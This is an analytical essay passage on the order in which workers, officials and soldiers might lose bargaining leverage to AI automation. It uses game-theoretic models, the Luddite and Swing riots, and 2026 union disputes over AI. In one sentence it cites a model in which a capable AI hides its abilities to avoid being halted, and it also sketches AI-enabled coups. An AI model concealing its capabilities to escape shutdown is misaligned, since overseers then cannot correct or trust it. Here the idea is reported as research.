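Without such forecasts, scenarios give some idea of the order in which groups might lose leverage. In *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, an American company automates programming and then AI research during 2027. Its AI becomes a trusted adviser to the government, and in 2028 special economic zones begin producing large numbers of robots and new weapons. In this scenario, AI researchers therefore become replaceable first, many office workers and officials soon afterwards, and manual workers and soldiers once factories have made enough robots.

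The groups lose leverage close together in the scenario because it assumes that automated AI research leads to superhuman AI within months, and that this AI then solves the problems of building robots. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's current contribution to AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario. That supports the scenario's early steps, which take place in one company's laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that factories, ministries and armies will change as quickly.

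*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives no dates, but its argument suggests that firms would replace people before governments stopped needing them. Employers face competition from rivals that use cheaper AI, and they have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions for human workers but not for AI. People also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which makes replacing them more attractive. Firms that grow rich from AI can then influence laws and public opinion, while a state that taxes their profits depends less on its citizens' work.

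This order depends on firms facing stronger competition than states do. That is usually true in peacetime, but a state at war can lose territory within weeks, and Ukraine turned to drones much faster than most firms have reorganised around AI. By the same argument, a country fighting for survival could automate soldiers' work before its firms automate office work.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how soldiers could also become replaceable before most other workers. A leader would need enough loyal machines to defeat or deter the army and enough AI to run the most important parts of the government, but would not need to automate shops or insurers first. This order depends on automated AI research speeding up weapons development and on officials rushing the new weapons into service. If the armed forces spent a decade testing them, as they have with many major weapons, firms and ministries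 would have time to replace much of their own staff first.

### Adoption lags compared

The three scenarios differ partly in how long organisations take to rely on AI that can already do their work. Some of the available evidence on these adoption lags is:

| Domain | Evidence of fast adoption | Evidence of slow adoption | What could delay replacement longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | A firm can give thousands of staff a chatbot in a week | Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors | Checking AI's work, and liability for its mistakes |
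| Public administrations | Most large US agencies gave chatbots to at least 10,000 staff | A tool for veterans' claims took over four years to go from pilot to active use, and still does not decide claims | Discretion, and laws that require a human decision |
| Armed forces | Drones took over much of the fighting in Ukraine in about four years | Major US weapons that have reached their first units took 11 years on average | Holding ground, making arrests and maintaining machines |

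These figures aren't directly comparable, because handing out chatbots is only an early step, while the 11 years for American weapons include development time. Still, they suggest an order. In peacetime, office staff in private firms would probably lose their leverage first. Officials who apply fixed rules might lose theirs at about the same time or earlier, and officials with more discretion would lose theirs some years later. Soldiers would follow, and police would probably be last. In a long war, frontline soldiers could lose their leverage first.

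The lag is only part of the delay, because AI will probably be able to do office work before robots can do most of a soldier's work. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI can do most office work in 2028 and robots can do most soldiers' work in 2034. If firms then take seven years to rely on these machines, administrations ten and armies eleven, workers lose their leverage in 2035, officials in 2038 and soldiers in 2045. Officials and soldiers lose theirs seven years apart, even though their lags differ by only one year.

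### The chance that losses come close together

All of these dates are very uncertain, so even groups with different expected dates could lose their leverage together. Suppose the date for each domain follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of eight years. This means there is about a two-thirds chance that the true date is within eight years of the median. Let m be the number of years between the medians of two domains and ρ the correlation between their dates. The gap between the dates then has a standard deviation of

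s = 8 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

and the chance that the dates are within five years of each other is

P = Φ((5 − m)/s) − Φ((−5 − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the medians are five years apart and the dates are independent, s is 11.3 and P is Φ(0) − Φ(−0.88), or about 31%. If the correlation is 0.8, s falls to 5.1 and P rises to 48%.

| Years between the medians | Chance of a gap under five years, independent dates | Same chance, correlation of 0.8 |
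|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 68% |
| 3 | 33% | 60% |
| 5 | 31% | 48% |
| 8 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 24% | 16% |

When the median dates for two losses of leverage are ten years apart, correlation between the dates makes the losses less likely to happen close together. Correlated dates tend to be early together or late together, so the gap between them usually stays near ten years. Independent dates are more likely to end up close, because the loss expected first can come unusually late while the other comes unusually early.

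The two dates are most plausibly correlated because automation in both domains depends on the same AI. Suppose each date is the year in which AI becomes able to do the work, which is the same for both domains, plus an adoption lag that varies independently. If the standard deviation is 7.2 years for the shared year and 3.6 years for each lag, the correlation between the dates is 0.8. But the shared year does not affect the gap between them, because if capable AI arrives ten years late, both losses are ten years late. The losses therefore come close together only if the adoption lags are similar.

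The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel differ by more than 20 years on when AI will match office workers. This disagreement affects the gap between domains only if an earlier date also changes how quickly organisations adopt AI or how long robots take to follow.

With the invented dates above and a correlation of 0.8, there is a 60% chance that firms and administrations will stop needing people within five years of each other. The chance is 34% for administrations and armies, and 16% for firms and armies. The correlation is probably lower than 0.8 for the two pairs that include armies, because replacing soldiers also depends on advances in robotics and on new factories.

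If all three domains have the same median automation date, the chance that they are all automated within the same five years is about 10% when the dates are independent and 42% when each pair has a correlation of 0.8. If the medians are spaced five years apart, with ten years between the first and last, these chances fall to 7% and 9%.

Faster adoption would close only part of the gap in the example. If every organisation halved its lag, firms and armies would stop needing people eight years apart instead of ten, because six of the ten years come from waiting for robots. AI that helped engineers design and build robots much sooner, as in *AI 2027*, would narrow the gap more. A pause in AI development could widen the gap if it began after AI could do office work but before robots could do a soldier's job. Firms and ministries could go on adopting the models they already had, while armies waited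 longer for machines that could replace their troops.

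## How the timing of losses changes the decision to resist

If firms stop needing workers ten years before armies stop needing soldiers, the soldiers could spend those years defending the workers or stand aside. If everyone becomes replaceable at about the same time, more people will have a reason to resist, but they may have less time to do it. Simple models from economics, political science and sociology help explain why people let others lose leverage, when a group would rather fight than let its power decline, and how a small protest can grow into a large one.

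### Losses imposed on one group at a time

Suppose a government plans to automate the jobs of workers, then soldiers, then officials, and all three groups vote on each step. The groups are the same size, and each considers only the step being voted on. Each step costs every person who loses a job €3,000 a year and gives everyone in the other two groups €1,000 a year through cheaper goods and lower taxes.

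| Step | Workers | Soldiers | Officials | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate workers' jobs | −3 | +1 | +1 | 2–1 |
| Automate soldiers' jobs | +1 | −3 | +1 | 2–1 |
| Automate officials' jobs | +1 | +1 | −3 | 2–1 |
| Whole plan in a single vote | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0–3 |

Every step passes, yet everyone ends up 1 worse off, so all three groups would have rejected the whole plan. Nobody would hold such votes in practice, but people can approve a step by going to work as usual while others lose their jobs.

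This only happens if each step gives the other groups less than 1.5. If it gave them 2 instead of 1, everyone would finish 1 ahead and would be right to accept the plan. The groups must also care little about one another. Soldiers who weighed workers' losses more than a third as heavily as their own would vote against the first step.

Soldiers who look ahead may still not defend the workers. If the government can propose every step regardless of earlier results, soldiers know that their own turn will come whether or not they defend the workers, so they may as well take the 1. They could agree with the workers to oppose both steps, but the workers would be tempted to break the agreement once their own jobs were safe.

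Foresight does help if a single defeat ends the whole plan. When the vote on the soldiers' jobs comes, soldiers and officials both see that approving this step will lead to the next one. Each group would gain 1 and lose 3 over the two steps, so they vote together and the plan stops. But they will already have let the workers' step pass, because they knew they could block the one after it. The workers end up with −3 and the other two groups with +1 each.

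People who lose their leverage also lose influence over later decisions. Suppose, then, that displaced groups lose their vote, but stopping a step still takes two votes against it. If the groups are short-sighted, the whole plan goes through as before. The government also has less reason to share the gains with people whose votes no longer count. If it stops sharing them, workers end up with −3, soldiers with −2 and officials with −1.

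Losing the vote also makes mistakes permanent. If displaced groups kept their votes, workers and soldiers would each be 2 worse off after the second step, and together they could outvote the officials and reverse both steps. Without votes, they can't. Soldiers and officials who look ahead must therefore act at the second step, because the officials will be alone by the third. (If a single group's refusal were enough, as in some of the earlier calculations, the officials could wait.)

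Dewatripont and Roland (1992), in *Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints*, show that a government can also use voters' foresight against them. They model a government that wants to cut jobs in a formerly planned economy while paying as little compensation as possible. A group that expects to be outvoted later may accept poor terms now, and the government can then use its votes against another group.

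For example, suppose workers expect soldiers and officials to approve a step next year that will make workers lose 3 and officials gain 1. Today the government offers a different plan, in which workers lose 2, soldiers lose 2 and officials gain 2. Workers and officials both prefer this plan to next year's step, so it passes, although workers and soldiers would have been better off if nothing had changed.

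Governments gain by going slowly only in some cases. *Gradualism versus Big Bang* (Wei 1997) finds that gradual reform can split opponents who would have blocked a sudden change. But if people prefer either kind of reform to no reform, the sudden version often has more support. So a government has most reason to spread out changes that people would reject as a whole. The tactic works both for the beneficial reforms Wei considered and for the example, where each step destroys more than it creates.

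Groups can also lose their leverage one at a time without anyone planning it, as would happen if software replaced office staff years before robots replaced soldiers.

### Fighting before power fades

Groups that do look ahead may decide to fight while they still can. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that a state growing in power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack first, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

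*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows that a similar mechanism can explain revolutions and civil wars, so it can also apply to a group facing its own government or employer. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize of 1 to divide. A group's chance of winning a fight is p₁ now and p₂ later, and fighting destroys a share c of the prize. A group that fights now and wins keeps what is left of both prizes, so fighting now is worth 2p₁(1 − c) on average.

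If it doesn't fight, the most the ruler can offer it now is the whole of the first prize, which is 1. Later, the ruler will offer only what the group could expect to win by fighting then, p₂(1 − c). The group therefore fights now if

2p₁(1 − c) > 1 + p₂(1 − c)

With p₁ = 0.7 and c = 0.1, fighting now is worth 1.26. If p₂ will be 0.2, peace is worth at most 1.18, so the group fights. If p₂ will be 0.5, peace can be worth up to 1.45, so the ruler can offer the group enough to keep the peace. The group fights if p₂ will be below about 0.29.

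The same figures show how much the ruler must give up now to prevent a fight:

| Chance of winning later | What the group will get later | What it must get now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.08 |

In the last case, even the entire first prize is not enough. In the other two, a group whose prospects are getting worse can demand more today. New York's typesetters got lifetime jobs in exchange for accepting machines that would end their trade. The model predicts this kind of deal when the loss is not too severe.

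These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If c were 0.2, the group would not fight even if its later chance of winning were only 0.2, because fighting would be worth 1.12 and peace up to 1.16. In the original example, a group with less than about a 56% chance of winning now would never fight, because fighting would be worth less than the first prize alone.

A longer future makes fighting more attractive. If a group has a 40% chance of winning now and a 5% chance later, with c again at 0.1, then over two periods fighting is worth 0.72 and peace is worth up to 1.05. Over four periods, fighting is worth 1.44 and peace up to 1.14, so the group fights even though it will probably lose. Someone who expects to be powerless for thirty years may accept odds that would be foolish in an ordinary pay dispute.

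The decision also depends on who keeps what the two sides save by avoiding a later fight. The formula assumes that the ruler keeps all of it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead uses the most that the stronger side could credibly promise. In the example with p₂ = 0.2, the ruler could win 0.72 of the second prize by fighting, so it could promise the group the other 0.28. Peace would then be worth up to 1.28 to the group, slightly more than fighting, and the group would accept it. On this assumption, the group would fight only if its later chance of winning were below about 0.18. The original formula may fit AI better, because a ruler who no longer needs people has little reason to share the saving with them, but this is a judgement about the ruler's behaviour, not a result of the model.

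### Why a slow decline may cause no fight

Powell's analysis also covers an indefinite future. If both sides are very patient, the declining side fights when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − c), exceeds c. With c at 0.1, a sudden fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. A fall from 0.7 to 0.2 spread evenly over ten periods is only 5 points per period, so the group might never do better by fighting than by making one more concession.

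Concessions can also shift power. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939, which refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. A port union that accepts automated cranes takes a similar risk, because the cranes could weaken its next strike.

In another of Fearon's models, which Powell explains, a weaker side keeps making concessions and never fights as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. Fighting can start when a single concession shifts power a lot. Powell finds that this shift must be fairly large if fighting always destroys a fixed share of the prize. An employer who automated one crane a year might therefore meet less resistance than one who automated the whole port at once, even if the dockworkers understood that every crane would eventually be automated.

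Gradual automation weakens resistance because it can divide people who lose leverage at different times, and it can leave even a united group without a good moment to fight. If workers, soldiers and officials were all going to lose their leverage suddenly and at the same time, each group would have a stronger reason to fight in advance. A joint fight would also be more promising, because soldiers and officials could still refuse to cooperate alongside the workers. All this assumes that the groups see the loss coming.

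### Promises made while leverage lasts

A binding promise could make both sides better off than a fight. In the example with p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.2, suppose the ruler guarantees the group 0.63 in each period. The group gets 1.26 in total, the same as it could expect from a fight, and the ruler gets 0.74 instead of 0.54. The ruler gains the 0.20 that fighting would have destroyed. But in the second period the ruler could cut the group's share from 0.63 to 0.18 without provoking a fight. If nothing prevents this, the group has no reason to believe the promise.

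Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites solved a similar problem by giving people the vote. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can threaten revolution only in some years. In those years the elite can pay the poor or give them the vote. The payments will stop when the danger passes, but with the vote the poor can keep choosing taxes and benefits.

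The decision to resist depends on how often people can threaten revolution. Suppose a revolution would be worth 4 a year to the poor over the long run, and the government can pay them at most 10 in any year and pays only when they can threaten to revolt. If they can do so every second year, the payments can average 5 a year, which is enough to prevent a revolution. If they can do so only one year in ten, the payments average at most 1, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote.

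People who can frequently threaten the government therefore have less need of a binding promise. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state. Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed to democratisation, but they think the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

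If AI takes away people's leverage for good, the threat will not return. A promise of payments alone would then be least convincing, and people would most need something permanent. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that people are harder to exclude once they vote and have formed parties. That difficulty may depend partly on voters' ability to strike or revolt, in which case the vote would become less secure as they lost that leverage.

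Mohseni applies the same reasoning to bargaining between people and AI. In that model, people who expect worse terms later stop the move to more capable AI, even when both sides could gain from continuing. A binding promise would avoid the loss, but it would have to hold against a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni concludes that such promises are most likely to work if people secure them while they still have leverage.

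Typesetters can sue a newspaper that breaks a guarantee of lifetime jobs, but a government that breaks a promise to the whole population may control the police who would have to enforce a court's ruling. Fearon mentions that the rising side could instead give away or limit some of its new power, so that the other side has less reason to attack. For example, a government might keep human crews on its armed drones. Because the crews can refuse orders, this limit needs less outside enforcement while it lasts, but the government could still replace them later.

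An advantage of staggered losses is that if workers lose their leverage first, soldiers and officials can still put pressure on a government that breaks its promises to workers. There may be nobody left to enforce a promise to any group if all three lose their leverage together. But staggered losses help workers only if soldiers and officials are willing to act for them, and the voting example gives a reason to doubt that. Workers might therefore do better to seek promises that also protect soldiers and officials, who would then have a stake in enforcing them.

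### How a few protesters become a crowd

Real workers and soldiers have to decide individually whether to resist, although so far we have treated each group as a single person. Someone who strikes alone will probably be dismissed. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) describes such decisions using each person's threshold, which is the share of the group that must have joined before that person will.

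In Granovetter's example, 100 people are standing in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the crowd is almost identical, but only one person riots, because nobody is willing to be second.

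Granovetter applies the same idea to strikes and expects teachers without secure jobs to have higher thresholds than teachers with secure jobs. Fear of replacement by AI could raise thresholds in the same way. But a severe loss could lower them, because people with less to lose may be willing to act with fewer others.

The effect of a shared loss can be very large. Suppose workers, soldiers and officials each make up a third of the population. Their thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each person can see how many people have joined in the whole population. A group that suffers a loss becomes angrier, and its average threshold falls to 35%. To find out how many people will join, start with those who need no company, add those who will join them, and repeat until the number stops growing:

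| Groups that have suffered a loss | Share of the population that joins |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 2% |
| Two | 5% |
| All three | Almost 100% |

The first two losses hardly change anything. The third lowers enough people's thresholds for joining the protests that each new participant brings in more. A government that saw how little the protests grew after the first two losses might reasonably conclude that the third would be safe.

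These figures are deliberately close to a tipping point. If a loss lowered the average threshold to 40%, only 3% of the population would join, even after all three groups had lost. Lowering it to 36% would bring in 8%, and lowering it to 35% would bring in nearly everyone. A shared loss therefore makes mass action more likely but does not guarantee it, and a survey of how angry people are would predict it poorly.

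People may also hide how they feel. Kuran (1991) argues in *Now out of Never* that many Eastern Europeans disliked their communist governments in private but supported them in public, so almost everyone underestimated the opposition. Once enough people lost their fear of speaking openly, others discovered how many agreed with them, and opposition grew very quickly in 1989. This is one reason a visible loss matters. If a government dismisses half a million people on the same day, each of them knows that many others have the same grievance, whereas if firms quietly stop hiring, graduates without jobs may blame themselves.

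A group may fail to act even when all its members want to, because nobody will go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the extreme case of a group in which everyone would join if just one other person acted. They then changed Granovetter's model so that people occasionally acted before their threshold was met, or failed to act once it was. A little of this randomness could start a movement that would otherwise never have begun, and the effect was much stronger in larger groups. The randomness also made outcomes depend less on whether one particular person was present.

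If workers, soldiers and officials lose their leverage at the same time, more people are affected, so under this model somebody is more likely to act first and others are more likely to follow. But even if the whole population protests, it will have little leverage if the government no longer needs its work.

### Time to notice and organise

The threshold model also leaves out how long people need to realise what is happening, find allies and prepare. Suppose each group becomes willing to act some years before it loses its leverage, because it can see the loss coming. Call this warning time w. Let g be the number of years between two groups' losses, and t the time they need to organise together once both are willing. The time they have for joint action, while both still have leverage, is

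w − g − t

If the result is negative, they have no time at all. With two years needed to organise, the formula gives:

| Warning before each loss | Losses together | Losses three years apart | Losses seven years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 6 years | 4 years | 1 year | None |
| 3 years | 1 year | None | None |
| 1 year | None | None | None |

The gaps of three and seven years match the invented dates used earlier, in which workers lose their leverage in 2035, officials in 2038 and soldiers in 2045. With six years' warning, officials become willing to act in 2032. They and the workers need until 2034 to organise, which leaves one year before the workers' refusal stops mattering. Soldiers become willing only in 2039, after both other groups have lost their leverage.

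Losing leverage at the same time gives workers, soldiers and officials no advantage in resisting unless they have enough warning. They may well notice late, because they can lose their leverage before they lose their jobs, so it may already be gone when dismissals begin.

Employers who expect a strike and rulers who expect a mutiny also have a reason to hide how close their machines are to replacing workers and soldiers. The reasoning is the same as in Mohseni's model, where a highly capable AI conceals its abilities if revealing them would make people halt it, as long as concealment is easy enough and unlikely to be discovered.

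Rapid change can leave either side too little time to organise. Kuran thinks Soviet conservatives failed to block the revolutions of 1989 partly because events moved so quickly. With more time, they might have removed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and sent in the army. The speed helped the crowds in 1989, but rapid automation would put workers, soldiers and officials in the conservatives' position, trying to stop a change already under way.

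Existing organisations shorten the time needed. Unions that already have strike funds and contacts among civil servants might need weeks rather than years, which would add nearly two years to every positive figure in the table. Soldiers usually have no such organisation, and their commanders may treat attempts to create one as mutiny.

The table below combines motive and leverage, assuming that people resist mainly when their own loss is close or has already happened:

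| Moment | Groups with a strong reason to resist | Groups with leverage | Groups with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered loss, after workers lose | Workers | Soldiers and officials | None |
| Staggered loss, just before officials lose | Workers and officials | Soldiers and officials | Officials |
| Synchronous loss, shortly before, with warning | All three | All three | All three |
| Synchronous loss, afterwards | All three | None | None |

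If workers lose their leverage first, soldiers and officials could still stop the government but have little reason to. If all three groups lose it at the same time, they all have a reason to resist, but possibly only after their refusal has stopped mattering. The best chance of joint resistance comes shortly before such a simultaneous loss, if people have enough warning to act. Without that warning, it is probably less dangerous for workers to lose their leverage first, because soldiers or officials might still resist out of sympathy or because they realise they will lose theirs too.

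## What past and present resistance to displacement shows

When English workers smashed machines in the 1810s and in 1830, hardly any soldiers refused to act against them. People who have lost work to industrial robots since the 1990s have seldom rioted, but some have moved to the radical right and others have stopped voting. Resistance to AI has so far been mostly short strikes, contract clauses and campaigns against data centres, and it has divided unions at least as often as it has united them.

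### The Luddites

The Luddites broke textile machinery in the English Midlands and North, mainly between 1811 and 1813. They came from several trades, and not all were fighting new technology. Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters had used frames for generations. They broke the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods, and many employers there raised pay for a time. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, faced machines that could do their job. They had asked Parliament to enforce old laws restricting machinery in the wool trade, but it repealed them in 1809.

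The government made frame-breaking punishable by death and sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In April 1812 more than a hundred Luddites attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, which its owner defended with a few workmen and soldiers. One soldier reportedly refused to fire because he might hit some of his "brothers", and a court martial sentenced him to a flogging. The other defenders fired, and the attack failed. Early in 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The machines kept spreading, and within a generation the croppers' trade had largely disappeared.

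### The Swing riots

Farm labourers resisted on a much larger scale in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830 labourers and village craftsmen burned barns and broke machines in the name of "Captain Swing", an invented leader. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

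To find out whether threshing machines caused the unrest, Caprettini and Voth searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for records of them in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of parishes with at least one. This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type, because early machines were profitable only for wheat and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes had about as much unrest as others before 1830, so any difference during the riots probably came from the machines.

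Each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots in the simple comparison and 6.4 to 6.6 in the comparison based on soil. Missing records explain part of the difference, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. The larger estimate is still probably too high. With an average of 0.062 recorded machines per parish, it implies about 0.40 riots per parish, but only 0.31 took place. Even the lower end of its margin of error, about 3.2 riots per machine, would account for nearly two-thirds of the riots, so the machines clearly mattered, although their exact contribution is uncertain.

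The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near a manufacturing centre as in more distant ones. Caprettini and Voth suggest this is because labourers near towns could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, on which many labourers had kept animals. Both results are tentative, but they suggest people riot more when they have no other way to earn a living.

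The rioters had some support among officials. Magistrates in Norfolk publicly advised farmers to stop using threshing machines and raise wages, until the home secretary told magistrates not to make such concessions. Former soldiers may have helped too, because unrest was more common in parishes that had probably sent more men to the Napoleonic Wars. But serving soldiers obeyed orders, and army units ended the riots. Courts passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19, and the government transported several hundred people to Australia. In Paris in July 1830, by contrast, some regiments had sided with the crowd and the king had lost his throne. English soldiers had plenty of leverage too, since no machine could do their job, but this didn't help the labourers because the soldiers were not willing to use it for them.

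The labourers still won some concessions, as many farmers raised wages for a while and some left their machines idle. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas that had riots, though the published article does not repeat this claim. The unrest also helped bring about the electoral reform of 1832, but most farm labourers could not vote until after the reform of 1884.

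### Robots, voting and withdrawal from politics

Industrial robots have displaced people more gradually, and the response has been mainly electoral. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*) studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A worker who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi, so a person's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have affected them. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread. They measured exposure by combining this estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was installing robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their attitudes to immigration and globalisation.

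*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found that exposure to robots also made people less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. Some people seem to give up on politics altogether. *Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (Gonzalez‐Rostani, 2024) found that workers exposed to technological change in several rich democracies were less likely to feel close to a political party.

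The best evidence on turnout comes from the United States. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compared areas that had gained many industrial robots with areas that faced strong competition from Chinese imports. Household income fell by similar amounts in both between 2000 and 2016. Robots reduced turnout at presidential elections by about a million voters over a typical eight-year period, while imports did not reduce it and slightly raised turnout in House elections.

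Chugunova and colleagues then ran an online experiment to find out why. Participants thought that layoffs caused by automation were more inevitable than those caused by imports, and that the federal government could do less about them. Political parties may reinforce this belief. Areas with more robots received fewer and cheaper campaign advertisements, and those advertisements were more likely to mention jobs lost to trade.

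Radical-right parties can gain vote share among workers exposed to automation even as turnout falls. Suppose 80 of 100 exposed workers vote, and 8 of them, or 10%, choose a radical-right party. If 10 of the others stop voting, the party's share rises to about 11% without any new supporters. Some workers probably do switch parties, but switching and not voting both make a broad coalition harder to build. Its organisers would have to persuade those who stopped voting that politics can still help them, and those who switched that their problem is automation rather than immigration or trade.

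They would also have weaker unions to work with. In a study of 15 Western European countries, Anelli and co-authors found that regions with more robots lost union density, mainly because jobs moved out of strongly unionised industries. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggests that the decline of unions helps explain why economic distress moved voters to the right. If so, a group that loses its work early may also lose the organisation it could have used to help others later.

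### Strikes and contracts over AI

Hollywood's writers resisted before AI could do their jobs. In 2023 they went on strike for 148 days (Carpenter, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract*). Actors were on strike for much of the same time, and together they stopped a large part of the industry. The writers' new contract set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms and barred studios from requiring writers to use AI or counting AI output as a writer's work. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99% of the votes were in favour of the contract.

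In 2026 the writers kept these protections without another strike, but added little to them. According to the writers' union's summary of the new contract (WGA, 2026), a studio must notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but it cannot veto the licence. Most minimum rates rose by only 1.5% in the first year. Better AI was probably not the main reason for these modest gains, because the writers also faced a shrinking industry and a health fund running short of money.

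A strike by mental health workers in March 2026 drew support from many workers in other jobs. About 2,400 mental health professionals at Kaiser Permanente, a health company, stopped work for a day in Northern California because they feared it was replacing therapists with AI. Kaiser denied doing so, according to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026). More than 23,000 nurses joined the strike. They already had a contract, and their union described their walkout as solidarity in National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold 24-hour sympathy strike March 18*. A union of building engineers also planned to take part, according to LACERA's *Kaiser Permanente One-Day Strike Expected to Affect Northern California Locations*.

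The nurses outnumbered the therapists by nearly ten to one, so colleagues can help each other before their own jobs are at risk. But both groups worked for the same company, and the nurses gave up only one day's pay. Supporting a strike as long as the writers' would have cost them far more.

Employers can also protect some staff and not others. In September 2026, journalists picketed the *Seattle Times* to demand a guarantee that AI would not replace anyone in the newsroom. The company had agreed not to use AI to interview sources or write stories, but the union said this left copy editors and photographers unprotected (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*). The reporters could have accepted the offer and left their colleagues to bargain alone. At ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, about 150 journalists and business staff held a 24-hour strike in April, partly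 over AI, after more than two years of negotiating their first contract (Poynter, 2026).

Managers have already used AI to keep work going during a strike. When journalists at the *Guardian* walked out in late 2024 over plans to sell part of the business, their employer used AI to write headlines, Vogt and Subasinghe report in *From Pinkertons to Tech Bros*. The striking journalists thought the headlines looked strange, but the paper still came out.

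A union representing nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University says the university is shrinking its workforce through "passive automation" (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*). The union has an interest in blaming AI, and universities reduce staff for many reasons. But there has been no mass layoff to strike against, so if the union is right, its members face a slow decline with no good moment to fight it.

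### Unions that gain from AI

Data centres divide American unions because building them creates jobs for some workers, while the AI they run may remove the jobs of others. Spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Without data centres, private nonresidential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March. The alliance represents more than 3 million workers, according to *Growth of data centers and AI expose tensions in organized labor* (University of Cincinnati, 2026).

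Construction unions have used their political influence to defend their work building data centres. Union opposition helped defeat data centre bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. National Nurses United, by contrast, supports a halt to construction. Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office workers, wants the whole labour movement to oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible.

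The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, has members on both sides of the dispute over AI data centres. Its president, Liz Shuler, wants "guardrails" on AI but opposes a moratorium on data centres, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. The federation has therefore stayed out of a popular campaign against them. Mills Rodrigo cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and opponents won ballot measures in the November midterm elections. Many of these voters may care more about electricity bills or noise than about jobs, so a union campaign against displacement might not win all of them over.

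Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that builders could use this public opposition to demand job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. The timing would favour them, because they lose most of their leverage over a data centre once it is built. But they have little reason to risk their own contracts for office workers unless they expect to need those workers' help later.

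### Laws and alliances

Workers agree more about how employers should use AI than about whether to build it. In an AFL-CIO survey of 1,200 workers, 95% wanted people rather than AI to decide on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if their employer was using AI to monitor them (WLRN, 2026). These results call for some caution because the AFL-CIO is a union federation and respondents could agree with such rules without giving anything up. Still, majorities this large suggest that unions could campaign together on these points.

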